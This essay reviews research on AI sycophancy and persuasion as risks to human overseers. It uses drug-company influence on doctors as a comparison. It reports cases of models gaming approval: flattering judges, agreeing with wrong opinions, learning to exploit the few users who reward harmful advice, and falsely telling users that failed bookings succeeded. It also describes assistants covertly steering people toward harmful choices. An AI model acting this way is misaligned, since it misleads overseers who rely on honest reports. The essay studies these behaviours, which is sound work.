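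*Following the Script* (2007), by the physician Adriane Fugh-Berman and Shahram Ahari, a former Eli Lilly sales representative, describes how drug companies deliberately tailored their approach to each doctor. Companies bought data on what each doctor prescribed and ranked doctors by how much they prescribed. Representatives also sorted doctors by temperament. They befriended sociable doctors and brought journal articles to aloof, sceptical ones, whom they might ask to explain what the articles meant. The approach to sceptics is the most relevant to AI overseers because it uses the doctor's pride in his critical judgement. He feels that he is teaching while he spends the visit going over evidence that the company chose.

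Ahari's account comes from one former salesman, and successful salesmen have reason to exaggerate their skill. Nobody has measured whether matching the approach to the doctor's temperament sells more than treating all doctors alike. The account is much better evidence that salesmen deliberately tailor their approach to each doctor than that this works.

Other evidence besides his word links payments to prescribing. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues examined data on 279,669 American doctors and four heavily promoted drugs. About 95% of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received even one meal connected with a drug were more likely to prescribe it over alternatives, with odds ratios from 1.18 for a cholesterol drug to 2.18 for an antidepressant. In 2021 Aaron Mitchell and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of payments to doctors. Thirty consistently found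 a positive link, and the other six had mixed results.

However, the payments could be a result of high prescribing rather than its cause. Suppose 100 doctors prescribe a drug to 20% of suitable patients and 900 others prescribe it to 5%. If the company buys lunch only for the first 100 and the lunches have no effect, the doctors who got lunch will still prescribe the drug four times as often. This objection is serious because Ahari says representatives lavished attention on the doctors who already prescribed the most.

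In a 2021 paper, Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller compared each doctor's prescribing of a drug before and after a payment from the company promoting it. Doctors who were about to be paid had not been increasing their prescriptions any faster than other doctors, but they prescribed more of the promoted drug in the months just after the payment. A company might still time its payments for when a doctor was already about to prescribe more, but the lack of an earlier trend makes that less likely.

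In 2017, Ian Larkin and colleagues studied 19 American academic medical centres that had restricted visits and gifts from sales representatives, and compared the doctors there with similar doctors elsewhere. After the restrictions, the promoted drugs' average share of prescriptions fell by 1.67 percentage points from 19.3%, a relative fall of about 9%. Individual doctors did not choose when the restrictions began, so changes in their own preferences are a less likely explanation. However, centres that adopt such rules may be changing in other ways too, and the fall was not statistically significant for every class of drug.

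These effects are real but fairly small given how much the industry spends to produce them. Not all of them are manipulation, since a representative may tell a busy doctor about a drug that suits her patients. Carey and colleagues found that doctors moved towards slightly less effective drugs after payments, by a margin too small to matter much to patients. When a promoted drug lost its patent, paid doctors switched their patients to cheap generics as quickly as unpaid ones did, so they were evidently still using their own judgement. Doctors were easier to sway where several drugs would work about equally well, and an overseer choosing between two defensible ratings may be similarly easy to sway.

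Drug companies also reach doctors they never pay. In a 2022 study of blood-thinning drugs, Leila Agha and Dan Zeltzer found that payments went disproportionately to doctors with many professional connections, and that those doctors' colleagues then also prescribed more of the promoted drug. The WinCapita scheme spread similarly, through a few well-connected members.

This evidence shows that expertise, even combined with a professional duty to the patient, isn't enough to prevent influence. It doesn't show that doctors are more susceptible than other people, because laypeople can't prescribe and so can't serve as a comparison group.

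### Where knowledge does protect people

Real knowledge of a subject usually makes people harder to persuade of falsehoods about it. Atir and colleagues found this with invented terms, and Stagnaro and colleagues found something close to it with political data. A 1985 experiment by Wendy Wood, Carl Kallgren and Rebecca Mueller Preisler suggests why. They gave students arguments against protecting the environment. Students who could recall little about the subject were more persuaded by longer messages. Those who could recall more paid attention to the quality of the arguments, because they could check them against what they knew.

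Knowledge helps only when people use it. Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that students rated false statements as more believable if they had seen them before, even when they knew the right answer. Repetition made the statements easier to take in, and the students seem to have treated that ease as a sign of truth without consulting what they knew. A reviewer who reads the same reassurance in every report from an agent could make a similar mistake.

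The most encouraging evidence about professionals comes from Kahan himself. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), he and his colleagues asked 253 sitting American judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to interpret statutes. The public's answers followed their cultural values, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not, even though the judges were as divided as the public over issues such as climate change and legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues suggest that professional training and practice teach lawyers to see which features of a legal problem matter, and that this habit keeps their other loyalties from influencing their answers.

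The problems were hypothetical, and nobody was trying to steer the judges by appealing to their values. The law students were only modestly less biased than the public, so the protection seems to require a lot of practice. Judges also work in an old profession, with settled methods and higher courts that correct their mistakes. People who assess whether an AI system is safe have fewer agreed methods, and they may wait years to find out whether a judgement was right.

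## Tests of language models: how far they fit answers to the person judging them

Drug companies have to teach their representatives to assess each doctor. A language model can learn something similar as a by-product of training, because developers train it to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers can study this with better controls in models than in salesmen, because they can ask the same model the same question thousands of times and change only the information in the prompt about the person asking.

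### When flattery pays

In *training on approval*, developers usually build a reward model, a program that learns from raters' choices between answers to predict how highly people would rate any answer. They then adjust the language model to make highly rated answers more likely. A rating doesn't show whether people liked an answer because it was right or because it pleased them.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 with every judge. A weaker answer deserves only 0.5, but it flatters one side of a dispute, such as whether a certain safety method works. Judges on that side add 0.3, so it scores 0.8 with them. Their opponents take off 0.3, so it scores 0.2 with them. The average scores are then:

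| How the model answers | Judges evenly split | All judges on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flatters the same side every time | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Flatters each judge's own side | 0.8 | 0.8 |

*Invented numbers. In the last column, the model flatters the side that all the judges are on.*

If the judges are evenly split, a model that always flatters the same side loses to an honest one. Flattery then wins only if the model can detect which side each judge is on. If all the judges share a view, the model doesn't need information about individual judges, because the same flattering answer always beats an honest one.

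Between these extremes, if a share *p* of the judges hold the flattered view, the weaker answer averages 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). This exceeds the honest answer's 0.7 only when *p* is above about 83%. The same formula applies to a model that guesses each judge's side and is right with probability *p*, so with these numbers, a model that guesses less accurately than that would score higher by answering honestly.

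Praise for a judge's competence works differently because few people mark an answer down for it. If praise raised the weaker answer's score by 0.3 with every judge, that answer would score 0.8 with all of them, however much they disagreed about politics or AI.

Real training shifts how often a model gives each kind of answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this shift favours agreement with a user's false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of training on approval. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e<sup>βr</sup>, where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Light training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than corrections.

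For example, suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing always earns 0.5 more reward than correcting. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65:

old odds = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

new odds = 0.43 × 1.65 ≈ 0.71

new rate = 0.71 / 1.71 ≈ 41%

With β = 4, the rate would be about 76%. A model that started by agreeing only 1% of the time would reach 1.6% with β = 1 and 7% with β = 4, so training does the least damage when the model already almost always corrects the user. If rewards vary from answer to answer, strong training can increase agreement even when corrections score better on average, because it makes a few flattering answers with exceptionally high ratings much more likely.

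Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in reward to raters who favour agreement. Real raters do favour it, but often only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. They often had good reason to prefer agreement, since many of the users' claims were true.

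The collections differed most where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's leaned against it by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, whereas Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. People may be more forgiving when an answer concerns their own conduct, but the two collections also contain different questions, so the comparison can't establish why the raters differed.

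Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for sycophancy. A small model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for versions trained on the opposite values. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

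### Learning whom to flatter

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could learn to single out the users who reward bad answers. The researchers trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist and saw a description of each user's character. Only 2% of the users would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving the other 98% proper advice.

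Standard sycophancy tests showed no change in that model, probably because they contained nothing resembling the few users it had learned to exploit. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings but backfired in another, where the model had been falsely telling users that their failed bookings had gone through. After the filtering, it stopped lying and began talking users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect.

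All the users were simulated, and some behaved implausibly. Williams and colleagues also thought that paid raters would be harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. They made an exception for raters who chat with the model, since conversation reveals a good deal about a person. Red-teamers and in-house safety researchers often rate answers this way.

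In a more recent experiment, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can't tell which users want flattery. They trained a small model to hold sympathetic conversations with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from none to half, then tested the model on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

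The original model told 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. Each ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers during training raised this figure by three or four points, and training without any of them left it unchanged. The trained models could still distinguish people at fault from those who weren't as accurately as before, but they became more likely to tell people in both groups that they were not in the wrong.

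Asking for honesty gave people almost no protection. When people at fault asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong, the training still raised the rate at which it endorsed them by 11 points, compared with 13 points for people who made no such request. An overseer who begins by asking for a frank answer might therefore gain less than she expects.

In the invented example above, flattery needed a large majority because the other judges punished it. Here, a minority of users could change the answers everyone got. Zhang and colleagues report that their model seldom tried challenging a user during training, so the users who would have preferred a challenge had little chance to reward one. A few vain raters could also shift a model's behaviour if the other raters are indifferent to flattery. For example, if a flattering answer scores 0.9 with a quarter of judges and ties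 with an honest one at 0.7 among the rest, it averages 0.75 and wins.

When users stated their goals during training, the model tailored its answers to those goals. It endorsed users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users who were at fault. The model had not done this when goals were hidden, because a user's opening message was a poor clue to what they wanted. Predictions of the goal based on that message were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

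The main experiment used one small model and simulated users, but the researchers also tested six published models that other teams had trained to be empathetic. When people who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the models differed in other ways too. The researchers had also registered a prediction in advance for two of the six, and it held for only one. As in the 2024 experiments, standard sycophancy tests missed most of the change.

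### Agreement with wrong opinions

Most measurements of sycophancy are simpler. Researchers give a model a question with a known answer, add a user's wrong opinion and see whether the model agrees. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way, using multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. The models had about seven billion parameters each, which was small even then. They agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

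That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway. A model choosing at random among four options would match the user's wrong answer 25% of the time without being influenced by it. So 63.7% is evidence of considerable deference, but it overstates how often a user's opinion led a model to abandon a correct answer.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how sure each model was before contradicting it. They asked seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each question 50 or 100 times, and counted a model as certain if it always gave the same answer. They then offered it a new, wrong option and asked whether it would switch. The models switched 10% to 29% of the time on average when they were certain, depending on the subject, and 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more often when they were uncertain.

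Llama 3.3 70B switched answers on 7% of the economics questions it was certain about and 77% of the others. GPT-5.4's rates were nearly equal in medical diagnosis, at 17% and 18%, but were 14% and 30% in business. An overseer who mentions her own view before asking a model for a second opinion will therefore sway it most on the hard questions, where an independent answer would be most useful to her.

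Language models sometimes change an answer when a user questions it without giving a reason. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of their verdicts. When the user contradicted them, they abandoned a correct verdict in 13–27.5% of trials. Jittham concludes that extra rounds of feedback make agents more sycophantic, but the reported figures are not fully consistent. The average model abandoned a correct verdict in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported fall is 6.3 points.

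### Claims of expertise

If models fit their answers to the standing of the person judging them, they should defer more to experts. Studies of this appear to conflict. Wang and colleagues had users claim to be beginners, intermediates or advanced experts, and each model's rate of agreement varied by at most 4.4 percentage points across the three levels. In the two models whose internal activity they examined, the patterns for the three kinds of user largely overlapped.

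*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, July 2026) reports a very large effect of status. The researchers gave three small models questions from American medical licensing exams, each followed by a hint that a certain person thought a particular answer was correct. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a wrong hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy to between 15% and 34%, while the same hint from a first-year medical student made almost no difference.

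Joswin and colleagues point out that Wang's team put the opinion before the question, whereas their own prompts put it after, when the model had already begun to process the problem. They did not try both orders, so their experiment can't show whether the order explains the difference in results. Both teams tested the same version of Llama, so the choice of models alone doesn't explain it.

A larger study from October 2026 makes prompt order a less convincing explanation. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 openly available models on about 42,000 factual questions. They also placed the opinion after the question, yet the models' accuracy varied by no more than two percentage points between users who claimed expertise in the subject, expertise in something else, or none. Seo and colleagues suggest that question type is part of the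 reason, because earlier studies often used questions whose answers people might dispute. That seems unlikely to explain the medical results, since exam questions have set answers.

The studies fit together better if what matters is whose opinion the prompt reports:

| Study | Who holds the wrong opinion | Position in the prompt | Effect of higher status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The user, who claims expertise | Before the question | At most 4.4 points |
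| Seo and colleagues | The user, who claims expertise | After the question | At most 2 points |
| Joswin and colleagues | Someone else, from student to physician | After the question | Very large |
| Guo and colleagues | Someone else, such as an attending physician | After the model's first answer | Usually more switching |

Seo and colleagues also attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert other than the user. This reduced accuracy by 16 points, the second-largest drop among the 21 wordings they tested. A model may treat a physician's view as evidence but discount a user's claim to be an expert, since anyone can type one. This explanation remains a guess, because no study has varied both the expert's status and whether the expert is the user while keeping everything else the same.

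Accuracy fell most, by 29 points to 28%, when the user presented the opinion as one shared with the model, as in "We think the answer is X." Hesitant users had the least influence. An overseer who talks to a model as a colleague, or sounds sure of herself, may therefore get more agreement than one who lists her qualifications.

In the comparison closest to oversight, some users told the model that they would be evaluating its response, while others said they always trusted AI expertise. Accuracy again differed by at most two points, so these models evidently did not give in more readily to a user who said she was grading them. But the test covered short factual answers, where a flattering answer is plainly wrong, and it would have missed a model that praised its judge while getting the fact right.

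### Stored profiles

Many chatbots now keep a summary of what they have learned about a user and add it to later conversations. Such a profile gives a model much more information about the user than a claim to be an expert does. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students replace their usual chatbot with another for two weeks, during which they sent an average of about 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models each student's history, or a profile drawn from it, and asked the models for advice about personal disputes.

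The profiles raised the rate at which models sided with the user by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference to GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model tested, or to Llama 4 Scout. Llama's agreement rose by 25% when it had the full conversation instead, but it also rose by 15% with an artificial conversation that came from no real user. So some of Llama's increase comes from having a long conversation in the prompt, and only the rest could be tailoring.

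The students also rated explanations of political topics. As in the invented example, the explanations moved closer to a student's own politics only when the model had correctly inferred what those were. The shift was about a quarter to a half of a point on a four-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred the views of 45% of the students somewhat accurately, and GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 71%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the effect of showing a model the user's own profile with that of showing it someone else's. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't, and put a one-paragraph profile before each one. The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, while someone else's had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o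 Mini. Placing a long conversation about mathematics and science between the profile and the message roughly halved the profile's effect.

The user's manner made a larger difference than the average profile did, even when the model had no profile of the user. Models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages when the writer seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% when the writer seemed open to it. A model could therefore agree too readily with an overseer known for hating contradiction, as her junior colleagues might. These studies show that models respond to information about the user. But the messages came from invented people, and neither study varied the user's professional standing, so it remains unclear whether experts get more flattery than others.

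### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on approval also went wrong in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

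OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have stopped the launch measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talked at length with each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version despite their impressions because the test results and user feedback were favourable.

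The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured approval, which training had been increasing, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. The expert testers compared the model with OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, so they had a standard other than whether they enjoyed the conversation.

This is one of the few cases where expert overseers seem to have partly resisted a flattering model, though their employer overruled them. It is weak evidence that experts are generally good at resisting flattery. OpenAI doesn't report how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers are uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they felt that half of all updates were slightly off, ignoring them this time would have been more reasonable than it now appears.

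OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even when the evidence rested on judgement and the user trials looked good. Returning to the older version did not end the problem, since Allan Brooks's mathematical delusion began afterwards, in May 2025.

### Agreement without a plan

None of these results shows a model pursuing a plan against its overseer. A model can favour agreeable answers because training made them more likely, without having a goal in doing so. Deference to a user may even have little to do with approval.

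Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models agree with users in order to please them. They added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the models could answer correctly. They told the models in some prompts that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The suggestion swayed the models about equally in both cases, whereas a model trying to please the user should have agreed less when the user would not see its answer. The models also deferred more to credible outside sources than to the user, and usually sided with the source when the two conflicted. The researchers conclude that much of what people call sycophancy is models learning from information in the prompt, which is useful, but giving too much weight to unsupported claims.

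In both versions of the privacy test, the model was told that its score depended only on factual correctness, so pleasing the user would not have raised its score. The test therefore can't show how a model behaves when the user's approval determines the score, as in training.

The same experiments suggest that a model with a low sycophancy score, which rarely accepts an overseer's mistakes, may also resist her when she corrects its own. When the user was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 accepted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. But Opus 5 also accepted suggestions from a reliable source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

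The 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues came closest to showing a model planning to deceive users. When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning often included statements of willingness to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. The training had rewarded the harmful answers, and the reasoning nearly always justified them. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, so the researchers did not treat these passages as proof of intent.

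Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which presumably discourage users too much. The improvement can be real even though Sonnet 5 went along with 78% of users' suggestions in the test described above, because Anthropic was comparing the model with its predecessor, and many of the suggestions it accepted were correct.

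OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. This is closer to deliberately tailoring answers to a judge, but it need not involve manipulation, since a model can consider how it will be graded and still answer honestly. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

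## Experiments with people: AI persuasion and the checking of AI answers

Tests of language models show how a system fits its answers to the person judging them, but finding out whether that person then decides badly requires experiments with people. An overseer could approve bad work because the system's arguments persuaded her or because of automation bias. Flattery could also make her too sure of her first impression to reconsider it.

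Expertise might affect persuasion, automation bias and flattery differently. An expert can recognize a weak argument, but she may still skip a check when the system is nearly always right, and she may enjoy praise for her judgement more than a novice would. Most experiments on persuasion and flattery used members of the public, and specialists appear mainly in research on automation bias.

### AI against champion debaters

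In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people who had a record of persuading others. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. In all, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

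People who talked to an AI moved about 13 points towards the position it argued for, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. Ordinary members of the public moved their partners 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and the top performers in a persuasion tournament 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved theirs 8.3 points, even though they had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. After they were coached with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, this rose to 9.7, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

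The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

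The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Participants had nothing to lose by being wrong about politics, and nobody had asked them to check what they read. An agent that submits a long report with its code might still have a similar advantage over a reviewer who has an hour to read it.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is more reassuring for elections than for oversight, because a reviewer may sign an approval the same afternoon. In the fourth experiment, AI also affected small decisions about real money. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave a charity about 21p more of a £1 bonus than the control group did, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about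 7p more.

However, the experts in these experiments were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were online survey participants. The closest result to one about expert listeners is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). This is only weak evidence that knowledge protects people from AI persuasion, because the lead would also shrink if well-informed listeners responded more to human persuaders.

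### Does a profile of the listener help?

If AI is dangerous to overseers because it tailors its arguments to them, giving a model information about its listener should make it much more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, seemed to show this effect in an experiment where 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were about 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was smaller and could have been due to chance.

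A much larger study found very little benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade about 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. They personalised the conversations in three ways. Some models received the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Others had been trained on conversations that included such details, along with facts such as age and party. In the third method, a separate program used all this information to pick the reply that seemed most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point.

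Telling a model to supply facts and evidence had a much larger effect, raising the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. The team also tried "moral reframing", which means recasting an argument to suit the listener's values, but it worked less well than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. This counts against the idea that appealing to an overseer's ideology would work especially well, at least when a model does it in a single conversation.

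Papers published in 2026, including *Annie, Are You Okay?* and *Personalized to Persuade*, still describe the evidence as mixed or conflicting. But Salvi's study and the 2025 study disagree less than they seem to. Salvi's headline figure compares an AI given information about its opponent with a human given none, so it combines the benefit of the information with the benefit of being an AI. The 2025 study compared AI with and without the information. Salvi's team could make that comparison too, but with 900 people spread over several kinds of debate, they could estimate the difference only roughly. One result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

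The figure of 0.43 points probably understates what tailoring can do, because a model with no profile can still adapt to what the person writes. In the same study, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. Some of that gain may come from tailoring during the conversation, which the comparison between personalised and ordinary models doesn't measure. The profiles also covered opinions and demographics, so these experiments provide little evidence about appeals to pride in one's own competence. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI-written messages fitted to people's psychological profiles did beat generic ones.

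Tailoring a system to its users may change how they feel about it more reliably than what they decide. *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes earlier research in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved the user's opinion of it without making it more persuasive. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), varying a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected users' trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on how much they gave to charity. *Tailored to you* (2026) mentions a study in which personalisation made people more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool. If someone who approves code likes the system, this may do little harm as long as she still runs the tests. Liking the system matters more for raters, because their scores shape the model.

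A developer can also make a model more persuasive without a profile of the user. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had models generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasiveness of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

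### Assistants with a hidden goal

In those experiments the AI argued openly for a position. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested covert influence on 233 people, who faced hypothetical decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and rated them again. One version of the assistant tried to help. Another was instructed to steer people secretly towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics.

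In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases with the covertly manipulative assistant and 60% with the one that also had the tactics. The rate with the helpful assistant is 28% in the paper's results and 36% in its abstract, so the effect is large by either figure, but its exact size is uncertain. In the emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the helpful one.

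The list of tactics added almost nothing to the assistant's effect. Akbulut's team similarly found that the number of manipulative cues a model used was a poor predictor of its effect. The list may even have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 29% of people who had talked to the assistant with the tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% for the other manipulative assistant. Still, 79% of the first group and 87% of the second found the assistant helpful.

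All three assistants had the participant's personality scores, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring contributed. The products were also imaginary and unbranded, so people had little to judge them by except the descriptions and the assistant's advice, whereas a reviewer who can run the code herself has more evidence.

People with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices, which conflicts with the idea that a high opinion of oneself is the main danger. Sabour and colleagues suggest that less confident people deferred to the assistant when they should have questioned it. But self-esteem is a general sense of worth, and someone with little of it can still be very sure of her skill as a programmer. The researchers also examined many traits, so one modest association could easily be due to chance.

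A single conversation poorly represents an overseer's months of work with the same system. Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) described a month-long trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 3,500 people. Over the weeks, participants sought more companionship from the AI but enjoyed it less, and moderately relationship-seeking models produced the strongest attachment. The trial concerned companionship, so it doesn't show whether an attached reviewer would judge a system's work less strictly.

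### Flattery and second thoughts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how flattery affects people's willingness to admit a mistake. In one, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends. The differences were larger in two other experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply.

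An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed that a person had written the one they read. Those who thought an AI had written it trusted it less and thought its quality was lower, but the flattery affected them about as much. The flattery had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. An overseer who knows that a model tends to flatter may therefore still fall for a compliment that looks like an impartial assessment.

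In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues came closer to measuring self-image. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, brief political conversations with flattering chatbots made participants more certain and more extreme in their views, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Flattering chatbots also made people believe more strongly that they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. The changes in certainty came from a one-sided choice of facts, whereas validation made the conversations more enjoyable. If that holds for oversight, removing compliments from a model's reports would make them less pleasant to read but no less misleading.

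Both teams relied heavily on chatbots set up to flatter or disagree, and comparing the two tends to exaggerate the effect of flattery. Suppose people start out 60% sure that they are right, and a flattering chatbot raises this to 62% while a critical one lowers it to 45%. The two groups would differ by 17 points, but flattery would account for only two of them. Cheng's team left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje's team found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, which were not told to flatter or disagree.

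Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants decisions from a set of 30, including investing, predicting the stock market and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to a chatbot while others did not. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's first leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from that leaning and made them more accurate where there was a right answer. A more sycophantic version reduced this benefit, but even that version did not push people further toward their first leaning than having no chatbot did.

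This is probably because a flattering chatbot can still mention something the person hadn't considered. People also became more confident in their decisions, which was at least partly justified because their accuracy had improved. But these decisions had little to do with anyone's reputation. A safety researcher who has publicly defended a testing method has more to protect, and her position is closer to that of Cheng's participants, who were discussing their own conduct.

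Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences to predict the result. About 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further towards their first leaning, and senior researchers were wrong about as often as junior ones. They made this error without anyone manipulating them, which is a reason to be cautious about experts' forecasts of AI influence, including those of the eight researchers whom Levy and colleagues surveyed about persuading overseers.

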